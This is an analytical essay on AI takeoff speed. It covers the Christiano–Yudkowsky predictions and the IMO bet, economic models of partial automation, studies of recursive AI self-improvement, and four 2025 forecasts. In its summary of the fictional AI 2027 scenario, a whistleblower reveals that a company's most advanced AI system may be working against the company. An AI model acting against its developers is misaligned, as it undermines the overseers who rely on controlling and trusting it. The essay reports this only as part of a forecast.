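Yudkowsky's "pretty darn prohibited" seems to be the clearest disagreement, since it means a spending boom on this scale would count heavily against him. But the next day he described the trillion-dollar research boom with a strange prototype off to one side, which allows much of the same spending. Investment can therefore show that he was wrong about how much money AI would attract without yet showing that he was wrong about how a takeoff would begin.

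Christiano and colleagues also recorded predictions about the order of events, which are more useful here. Christiano did not expect automated researchers to carry out the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help before world output had doubled over a four-year period, though he allowed that they might appear early in that doubling. He also ruled out a giant project in which Google automated its own work without large economic effects outside the company. If either happened while growth was still ordinary, it would be strong evidence against his predicted order.

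Christiano listed other signs that would favour Yudkowsky's view: AI that looks very capable but adds little value, slow growth of the AI industry, and sudden breaks in the relation between a model's size and its performance. Yudkowsky said that if a company was preparing to build a factory able to copy itself, including its chips and solar panels, the world would clearly be developing as Christiano expected.

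Economic growth was the obvious thing to bet on, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the world ended. He and Christiano agreed that a 10% rise should not count if the economy was recovering from a pandemic. Christiano later proposed terms that would let Yudkowsky win sooner, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The bet would put a 25% chance on automation causing four consecutive years of more than 10% growth before 2045. Yudkowsky would win early if it became clear that too little time was left, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

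Four years of 10% growth would raise output by only 46%, so this is an easier condition to meet than Christiano's four-year doubling. He thought such growth was very likely to come before catastrophe. Much of the doubt behind his 25% was about when AI would transform the economy, since he also gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems over two days. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance, and Christiano used 16% when he wrote up the bet.

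In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. There was still some uncertainty over whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year. Christiano had wanted the stricter version, according to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

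Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability Christiano had, so he earned one bit of credit under the rule Christiano proposed. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depends less on smooth scaling than he thought. He expected it to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

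The bet's result is better evidence about how soon AI will be powerful than about whether large social and economic change will come first. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* lists several things the bet could not test, including whether progress is smooth in crowded fields and whether heavy investment comes before AGI. Few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, it had little economic importance, and there was hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate.

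Someone could also have expected a gold medal without sharing Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, and one commenter took his side of the bet for different reasons. Christiano replied that most people working in deep learning would probably also side with Yudkowsky and go above 16%, though he guessed that most AI academics would side with Christiano. Another commenter pointed out that a lucky set of problems might let a specialised program win gold without much general ability. This did not happen, since OpenAI's model was a general language model. But its medal is not evidence about whether output will double before AI can automate research.

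## Economic models of partial automation before full automation, 2021 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from history and analogy, so it was often hard to tell how many years of visible change either expected. Economists and forecasters have since turned many of the same arguments into equations. Their predictions range from almost no extra growth to output doubling within months. Much of the difference comes from how much work they expect AI to take over and how much they expect the remaining work to limit output.

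Davidson wrote his first report on this subject in 2021. As *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises it, economic growth used to depend on a loop in which new ideas supported more people, who then had more ideas. AI could add a second loop, in which new ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. In his 2023 report, he examined how long the world would have AI that could automate some but not all cognitive work.

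### Davidson's model of the years before AGI

Davidson starts by estimating the computing needed to train AGI with 2020 methods. His median guess is 10³⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The largest training run when he was writing had used about 3 × 10²⁴. Better methods reduce the computing needed, so he combines methods and hardware into a single quantity called effective compute. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing, effective compute has doubled.

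He then estimates how much less effective compute it would take to train AI that could perform only 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020. His best guess is 10,000 times less, but he thinks anything from ten times to 100 million times is plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it roughly 100,000-fold. Comparisons of human brain size and intelligence suggest a gap of only about 100-fold.

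The gap could be much wider if AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others. Davidson thinks people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest.

The time it takes to cross the gap depends on how quickly effective compute grows:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of methods × computing per dollar × dollars spent

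Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Research spending then grows faster, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. In a simple version of the model that leaves out help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year later, and crossing the gap takes eight years. It takes 12 years in a fuller version with more bottlenecks.

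In Davidson's model, AI shortens the 12 years to five by doing some of the research. He estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Faster progress then leads to AI that can automate more of the research. When he ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, the median was about three years, partly because in some runs AI research was much easier to automate than other work.

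According to Open Philanthropy's published summary, AI that earned tens of trillions of dollars a year would attract so much investment, and speed up research so much, that AGI would probably follow within about ten years unless it was extremely hard to build. This is a reason to doubt that there will be decades of enormously profitable AI before AGI. The boom that Christiano expected to give people warning would also shorten the time they had to respond.

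### His odds

Davidson adjusted the model's results for sudden jumps and practical delays that it left out. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives the odds he reached in 2023, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs far less computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
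| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The interval is longer for AI research because Davidson expects AI to reach the 20% mark there first. The last column uses a training requirement 100,000 times lower than his median, which makes a takeoff of under a year much more likely. He warned that his probabilities were "very much in flux", especially the 10% for under three months.

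The Open Philanthropy version gives nearly the same odds, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Davidson's later papers mainly cover what happens once AI can do all AI research, so they build on these estimates more than they revise them.

### Why his output figures come too early

The model also produces figures for world output. These are the median doubling times before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, with the equivalent annual growth rates:

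| Years before full automation | Doubling time of world output | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

On these figures, growth would be clearly unusual for about five years before full automation. But the model assumes that companies use AI as soon as it can do a task profitably, and Davidson says this makes the growth rates too high. If companies took three years to adopt each new system, the 9% growth would appear two years before full automation instead of five, and the 33% growth would appear a year after it.

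Davidson left the delays out because they depend on regulation, caution and competition, which are harder to forecast than AI capabilities. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he says the speed of AI's impact is probably the more important question. He also points out that the delays may change in length. If companies take years to adopt weak AI but only months to adopt strong AI, the economic effects would arrive later but more suddenly.

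AI companies might add to the delay. A company with a new model could put its staff and chips into selling it or into using it to build a better one. If the company thinks AI can speed up its research, it may favor building the better model until progress slows. Davidson therefore expects much less time than the economic model predicts between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI being able to kill everyone. He thinks AI could even gain that ability first.

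He was similarly unsure about Christiano's test. His best guess was that a couple of doublings of output would take three or four times as long as the next, which is close to the test's boundary. He thought there was a more than 20% chance that one would take over eight times as long as the next.

### How unautomated work holds back output

Even without delays, AI that does half the work may not raise output very much if people still have to do the other half. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs produces. A simple one is

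output = 1 / (s/M + (1 − s)/H)

where s is the weight on automated tasks, M is how much of those tasks machines do, and H is how much of the other tasks people do. Everything starts at 1. This is Hanson's formula for combining two sectors, with weights added and a power of −1.

The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at infinity one task can fully replace another. At 0.5, doubling the price of one task relative to another reduces its relative use by only about 30%.

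If automated tasks carry half the weight and AI makes them unlimited, s/M falls to zero and output doubles, to 1/0.5. If they carry a fifth of the weight, output rises by 25%, to 1/0.8. Adding more AI workers would not raise output further, because machines are already doing as much of those tasks as anyone could use.

The middle column below shows the result for other shares of the work. The right-hand column shows the result if people who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones.

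| Weight on automated tasks | Output if people stay at their old tasks | Output if people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain from automation comes near the end, when AI already does most of the work. Suppose AI takes over another two percentage points of the work each year and people stay at their old tasks. Automation then raises output by 2% in the first year, about 4% in the year after AI's share reaches 50%, 11% in the year after it reaches 80%, and 25% in the year after it reaches 90%. Output first doubles in a single year when AI's share goes from 96% to 98%. Growth would therefore stay fairly modest for about 40 years, then rise sharply over less than ten.

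But bottlenecks keep growth modest for long only if automation is slow. If AI went from doing 20% of the work to 80% in three years, output would quadruple in that time even if nobody changed jobs. The economy would look ordinary until AGI only if there were also long delays in adoption, a shortage of physical equipment, or much stronger complementarity. For example, with an elasticity of 0.2, this kind of formula gives Jones's result that replacing half of the economy's inputs raises GDP by only 19%.

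Davidson chose an elasticity of about 0.67 and let people move to other tasks. In his model, automating half the tasks raises output two- to eightfold, depending on how many AI systems are running. He also assumed that machines and buildings do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. He guessed that unlimited AGI, without more equipment or better technology, could raise output only four- to sixfold.

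### Low growth, explosive growth and early investment

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Savings on labour would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. He expected GDP to rise by around 1%, since companies would also invest more.

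Bottlenecks do little to explain why this estimate is so low. If AI could do 4.6% of tasks for free and without limit, the formula above would still give a gain of only about 5%. The estimate is low mainly because Acemoglu assumes that AI will take over few tasks in ten years and save a modest amount on each. It is reasonable for AI that stays near its 2024 abilities, but it can't be used to predict what would happen before AGI if AGI arrived within the decade.

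In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered whether AI that could automate a substantial part of all valuable work would lead to explosive growth, meaning growth ten times faster than is usual in today's richest countries. They reviewed about a dozen arguments for and against, and thought the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century was about even.

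One argument in favour is that AI could create increasing returns to scale. If a country doubles its factories and its workers, output doubles. If it also doubles its researchers, they improve its technology and output more than doubles. A country can't normally double its workforce by spending more, but it could buy twice as many AI workers, and the extra output would pay for still more.

Erdil and Besiroglu complained that people who expect physical limits or scarce inputs to prevent rapid growth rarely work out how much growth those limits would still allow. For example, if equipment limited the rise in output to sixfold, as Davidson guessed, output could still grow by 25% a year for eight years. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that they were using economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone had tested them, and they advised against putting much confidence in their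 own estimate.

Their even odds also don't show whether widespread automation would come well before AGI or result from it. Epoch AI, a research group some of whose staff expect broad automation before automated research, built a model that can represent the period of partial automation. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) combines a model of how computing improves AI, a model of which tasks AI can then automate, and a growth model in which research gets harder as easy ideas run out. Users can change the assumptions and compare scenarios.

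*GATE*'s most useful difference from Davidson's model is how it treats investment. Davidson chose the point at which investors recognize AI's potential and how fast their spending grows after that. In *GATE*, investment depends on its expected return, and expanding too quickly costs extra. Suppose automation will eventually double a world output of $100 trillion a year. Bringing it forward by one year is then worth about $100 trillion to the world, so spending trillions on chips could make sense while AI is still earning very little. Private investors would keep only part of that gain and would want to be paid for the risk. Still, a model like this gives a reason to expect large changes in investment before large changes in output.

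### When AI research is automated first

AI could reach superintelligence before much of this growth happened if it automated AI research first. This could occur through a software intelligence explosion, which is runaway progress from AI improving AI software without more hardware. It could be much faster than progress that depends on chips, because a company can use a better model in its research almost immediately, while a chip factory takes years to build.

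Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The paper's co-authors include Davidson and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reported that its model led 26% of its research work in August 2026.

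Whether the explosion continues depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, because the added researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1.

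Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes three months, and twice as many researchers always do twice as much work. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. Ten doublings take about 13 months, and by then progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take over 13 years.

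Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about 18 months. Davidson's 2023 model had already used an r of about 1.25, based on what he called a shaky estimate of research spending.

These figures come from periods when human researchers did the work and computing grew quickly. They may not hold when millions of AI systems share a fixed number of chips, and r could fall below 1 once the easier improvements have been made. The estimates are a good reason to take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but they don't show how far it would go.

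#### The time each round takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than the usual equations suggest, in which an AI benefits from each improvement at once. In practice, a company has to build each new system before that system can help develop the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that progress can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

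He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if an AI's ability A starts at 10 and improves at a rate of A × ln A, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time and about 25 million after two.

Long training runs could therefore prevent a true runaway, but they would not necessarily give the economy time to catch up. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can take three months or more. If each generation took three months and was four times as capable as the last, AI would be 256 times as capable after a year, while many companies would still be on the same annual budget. AI developers could also shorten the time between generations by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

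### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI is already improving AI quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Full automation isn't necessary for this, and it wouldn't be sufficient if ideas became hard enough to find. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

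return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better methods on AI ability > 1

They calculated the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assumed that both were tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. They estimated the effect of better methods from the relation between computing and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. This gives a value of about 6.5. The remaining number, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

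Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point, compounded. They based this on reports from Anthropic's staff that Claude made them about four times as productive, and on the 16 points Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

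They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, because staff were judging their own productivity. Helping people work faster also raises total research by less than it raises their own output, since experiments need computing as well. For both reasons, the real gain is smaller than 9%.

Other uncertainties have the opposite effect. The 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast methods are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7.5%. Research effort has probably been growing faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again.

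So it is fair to conclude that there was no clear sign of self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026, but that does not show AI was safely below the threshold. Chan and colleagues also judged that the threshold had not been reached and that newer systems were probably approaching it. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%.

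### The shortage of computing for experiments

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides final training runs. If ideas and experiments are complements in the way described above, with equal weights, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace of research.

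How serious this is depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments do have to grow, the limited data available would rule out a software explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better predictions would let them do more with the same chips. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing was inconclusive.

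There is also evidence that many improvements in methods work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which an AI's ability equals its computing multiplied by either its methods or its computing, whichever is smaller. With computing fixed at 10, improving the methods from 5 to 10 raises ability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until computing also increases.

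An intelligence explosion could also be limited to certain abilities. Companies can quickly check whether a change makes a program run faster, but not whether a legal strategy or a new product is a good idea. AI might therefore become vastly better at improving AI software while staying mediocre at much of the work people are paid to do. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI research would then be automated while the economy still looked ordinary, but superintelligence might not follow soon.

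If neither kind of acceleration happens soon, further progress will depend more on buying chips, and spending on them can't keep growing for long without economic growth. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on AI computing and tripled that every year, after four years they would be spending $81 trillion a year, most of today's world output. If spending grew at anything like that pace, cheaper chips would delay this limit by a few years at most. After that, computing could grow quickly only if AI had already made the economy much larger. The models therefore suggest that AI will either automate its own research within the next several years, perhaps before output changes much, or have to transform the economy first to pay for further progress.

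## Four forecasts of 2025 and the world each describes just before superintelligence

In 2025, several forecasters described the coming years in enough detail to show which changes they expected first. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's effects will take decades to spread. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, expected AI to take over much ordinary work before it could take over research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expected a new kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence with little economic effect along the way. A book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tells a similar story.

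Of these, only Erdil and Barnett expect AI to have put large numbers of people out of work before it can take over research.

### *AI 2027*: faster research inside one company

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In late 2026, a year before superintelligence, OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year and spends $40 billion on computing. The AI computing in use worldwide cost about $1 trillion, and AI uses 2.5% of American power capacity. Share prices have risen 30% that year. Newly qualified programmers struggle to find work, but people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. About 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and China's leaders have begun merging the country's AI research into one national project.

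So investment and politics change before the threshold, and work has started to change. But OpenBrain's revenue is only 0.035% of world output, and GDP isn't "ballooning" until December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives.

OpenBrain gets so far ahead of the economy because it trains its models mainly to speed up AI research and keeps the best ones for its own use. The middle column below compares its progress on algorithms with what its staff would achieve without AI.

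| Date in the story | Speed of progress on algorithms | What customers can buy from OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Agent-1, which is useful but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | 3 times | A cheaper Agent-1, but not the new Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4 times | The same |
| June 2027 | 10 times | The same |
| August 2027 | 25 times | Agent-3-mini, which is better than a typical OpenBrain employee |
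| September 2027 | 50 times | The same |

These speeds apply only to improvements in algorithms, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall AI progress about five times as fast.

In AI 2027, Agent-3-mini goes on sale in July, five months before superintelligence, and a large business could take that long to choose a supplier. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's most advanced system may be working against the company. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. By then OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

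The big changes in output follow in 2028, when AI systems plan new factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In the scenario, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly thirtyfold) within a few years, which would take a 3% annual rate to about 95%. Nearly all of that growth would come after superintelligence, so this is the kind of takeoff that Kokotajlo had said would probably fail Christiano's four-year test.

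This order depends on how quickly AI improves in 2027, when it goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought this step could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so it could take ten weeks or five years. Almost nobody outside the company would have time to react if it took ten weeks. If it took five years, rival companies would release similar systems, businesses would adopt them, and large economic change could easily come before superintelligence.

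#### Revisions and gradings

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Its authors have since explained that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland said on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). In the story, OpenBrain builds an AI in March 2027 that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer. Lifland's own median for this milestone was 2030. In July 2025 the group updated its model, which pushed the median date for the milestone back by a year and a half.

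According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, when the authors first graded the scenario against events, they judged that the world was moving at about 65% of its pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 49 months, until about May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months, until about November 2028. These dates are rough because the scenario's pace changes so much in 2027.

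An average can also hide the part of a forecast that matters most for the order of events. Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development. It added that, by the forecasters' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The article also described businesses struggling to fit AI into their work. A commenter replied that such anecdotes should carry little weight compared with AI companies' revenue, which was growing so quickly that many businesses must be adopting AI.

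If the newsletter was right about research and the commenter was right about revenue, AI was entering ordinary business well before it had much effect on AI research. That would fit Erdil and Barnett's forecast better than *AI 2027*. But in that scenario, research speeds up most sharply in 2027, so a slow start doesn't rule out its order of events.

### *AI as Normal Technology*: decades of adoption

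Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a last year before superintelligence, because they consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that no capability threshold will have sudden effects. They think businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

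When Kokotajlo's group asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices that people and institutions have yet to make.

They argue that AI has its effects when people use it, which happens several slow steps after a laboratory result. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated these steps with software. Researchers develop language models, and companies build them into products such as code editors. Individuals then start using these products to make simple apps. Much later, people and organisations change their habits to take full advantage of the products, perhaps until everybody expects software made just for them.

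Better AI can speed up the first two steps, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it does little for the last two. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone involved can see the harm caused by the delay. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made those parts quick. The slow part is often a legal requirement or a decision that several organisations have to make together.

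In September 2025 they published figures on AI use in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A survey of American doctors found that 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but took about another year to reach 200 million.

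These figures show that access to AI is a poor guide to how much people use it, but they are much weaker evidence that the delay will last for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. That one product change removed most of a barrier that had lasted nearly a year, though changing how a hospital assigns responsibility for a diagnosis is presumably harder.

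They don't expect AI to stop improving. In 2025 they warned readers disappointed by GPT-5 not to treat the model as support for their view, and said a sudden breakthrough shouldn't count against that view either. They also expect AI's eventual effects to be large, since they compare it with electricity and expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

#### Can AI improve itself past the delays?

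Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to different views of where AI progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely on its own in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect researchers to keep learning from how people use their products, so slow adoption would also slow later research.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, attacked Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast on this point. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

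AI as Normal Technology replied that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the AI, and a better design can't remove them. It also said that AI research was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. But it acknowledged in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did reach that stage.

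Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and other places where many people must agree before anything changes. It is weaker for research inside an AI company, where Davidson expected almost no deployment lag. AI could therefore cross the research threshold while the rest of the economy is still adopting older systems as slowly as they expect.

Whether this would matter depends on what such a system could then do in the outside world. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow institutions to keep growth ordinary, but only until AI is capable enough to get around them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will become that capable. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at either forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The failure of either prediction could prove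 them wrong.

*AI is not normal technology*, a review by oliviahelens, makes a different complaint. It accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes the technology normal. The reviewer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will still be recognisable in 2035, and so disagrees mainly with their idea of what AI will eventually become, and much less with their forecast for the next ten years.

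#### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025 the two groups set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until truly human-level AI arrived, and that life would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed such AI within the next decade. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, but thought it might still fail at everyday tasks at the end of the 2020s. Both thought a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be dangerous.

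They still disagreed about growth. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to bring gradual yearly gains, as earlier technologies had. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to radically transform the world within ten years. They thought progress would be continuous but would accelerate sharply around the time AI automated AI research.

The two forecasts are therefore hard to tell apart using economic figures from before that point. If growth is still 3% in 2027, that will fit both. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would do more to show which is right.

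### Erdil and Barnett: ordinary jobs first

Erdil and Barnett predict the reverse order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect several waves of automation to cause large-scale job losses and change public opinion about AI before it brings explosive growth or rapid medical progress. These waves could span several years or even decades. Economic growth would accelerate as AI took over more tasks, perhaps to ten times today's rate.

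If Erdil and Barnett are right, legislators in the last year before superintelligence would already have spent years dealing with voters who had lost their jobs to AI. Investment would also be enormous, because they expect progress to come mainly from building more computing capacity, and customers across the economy would be paying for it. Epoch AI's *GATE* model quantifies a similar scenario.

They start with the economic value of research. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute roughly 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth, to research and development. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. An AI company would therefore find far more customers outside laboratories. Businesses that pay for research also lose much of the benefit to competitors who copy the results.

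Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing long studies. They expect that AI able to do all of this could already do most routine jobs, so businesses would have automated many of those jobs first.

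This evidence is less convincing for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers do most of their work on computers rather than with physical materials such as tissue samples. An AI company can also keep much of the benefit of its research by using the results in its next model. So Erdil and Barnett may be right that AI will create most of its value in ordinary work, but a company might still automate AI research first to stay ahead of its rivals.

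The shortage of computing for experiments is a better argument for their view. Without that shortage, they thought runaway software progress had about an even chance of happening. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment in American manufacturing at 0.7. If effort and experiments in AI research had the same elasticity and equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress only about fivefold. Further gains would require more chips, and producing them would involve much of the wider economy.

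Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely but can't rule it out. If the elasticity were 1 or more, their main reason for expecting the economy to change first would be much weaker.

In a forum discussion of Erdil and Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two agreed with a critic that AI would eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, but didn't see how this undermined the claim that most of AI's value would come from broad automation. The two claims are compatible, but most of that value could still arrive after superintelligence. If an AI company handed nearly all its research to AI while most office workers still had their jobs, Erdil and Barnett would be wrong about which comes first, even if most of AI's revenue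 later came from office work.

### A new method that few people notice

All the forecasts above assume that advanced AI will develop from systems that companies already sell. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues instead that language models will probably never become superintelligent, and that superintelligence will come from a method nobody has invented yet, one that learns more like a human brain.

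He guesses that once an early version does something impressive, superintelligence might take only zero to 30 person-years of further research. Ten researchers could do 30 person-years of work in three years, and a hundred could do it in under four months. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers thinking at 50 times human speed by September, or over a million person-years of thought each month.

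Byrnes bases this partly on the human brain, which has hardly changed since people were hunter-gatherers, even though people have since worked out farming, chemistry and space travel. He concludes that a fairly simple method of learning must underlie all these abilities, and that a small group could find it. This puts him close to Yudkowsky's side of the 2011 debate. Hanson's reply about accumulated knowledge is weaker against Byrnes than it was then, because a new AI could read most of that knowledge on its first day.

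In Byrnes's forecast, the new method might have no customers a year before superintelligence and be known only to a few specialists. The rest of the economy could be in almost any condition by then, because he doesn't expect language models to develop into the dangerous system. They might have caused a huge investment boom and widespread job losses, or they might have disappointed everyone.

So large economic change could come first and still prepare people much less than they had hoped. Engineers would have spent years testing safety methods on language models, and some of those methods might not work on an AI that learns differently. New laws might not apply either, for instance if they covered only companies with very large computing budgets. Public concern about AI and experienced regulators would still help somewhat.

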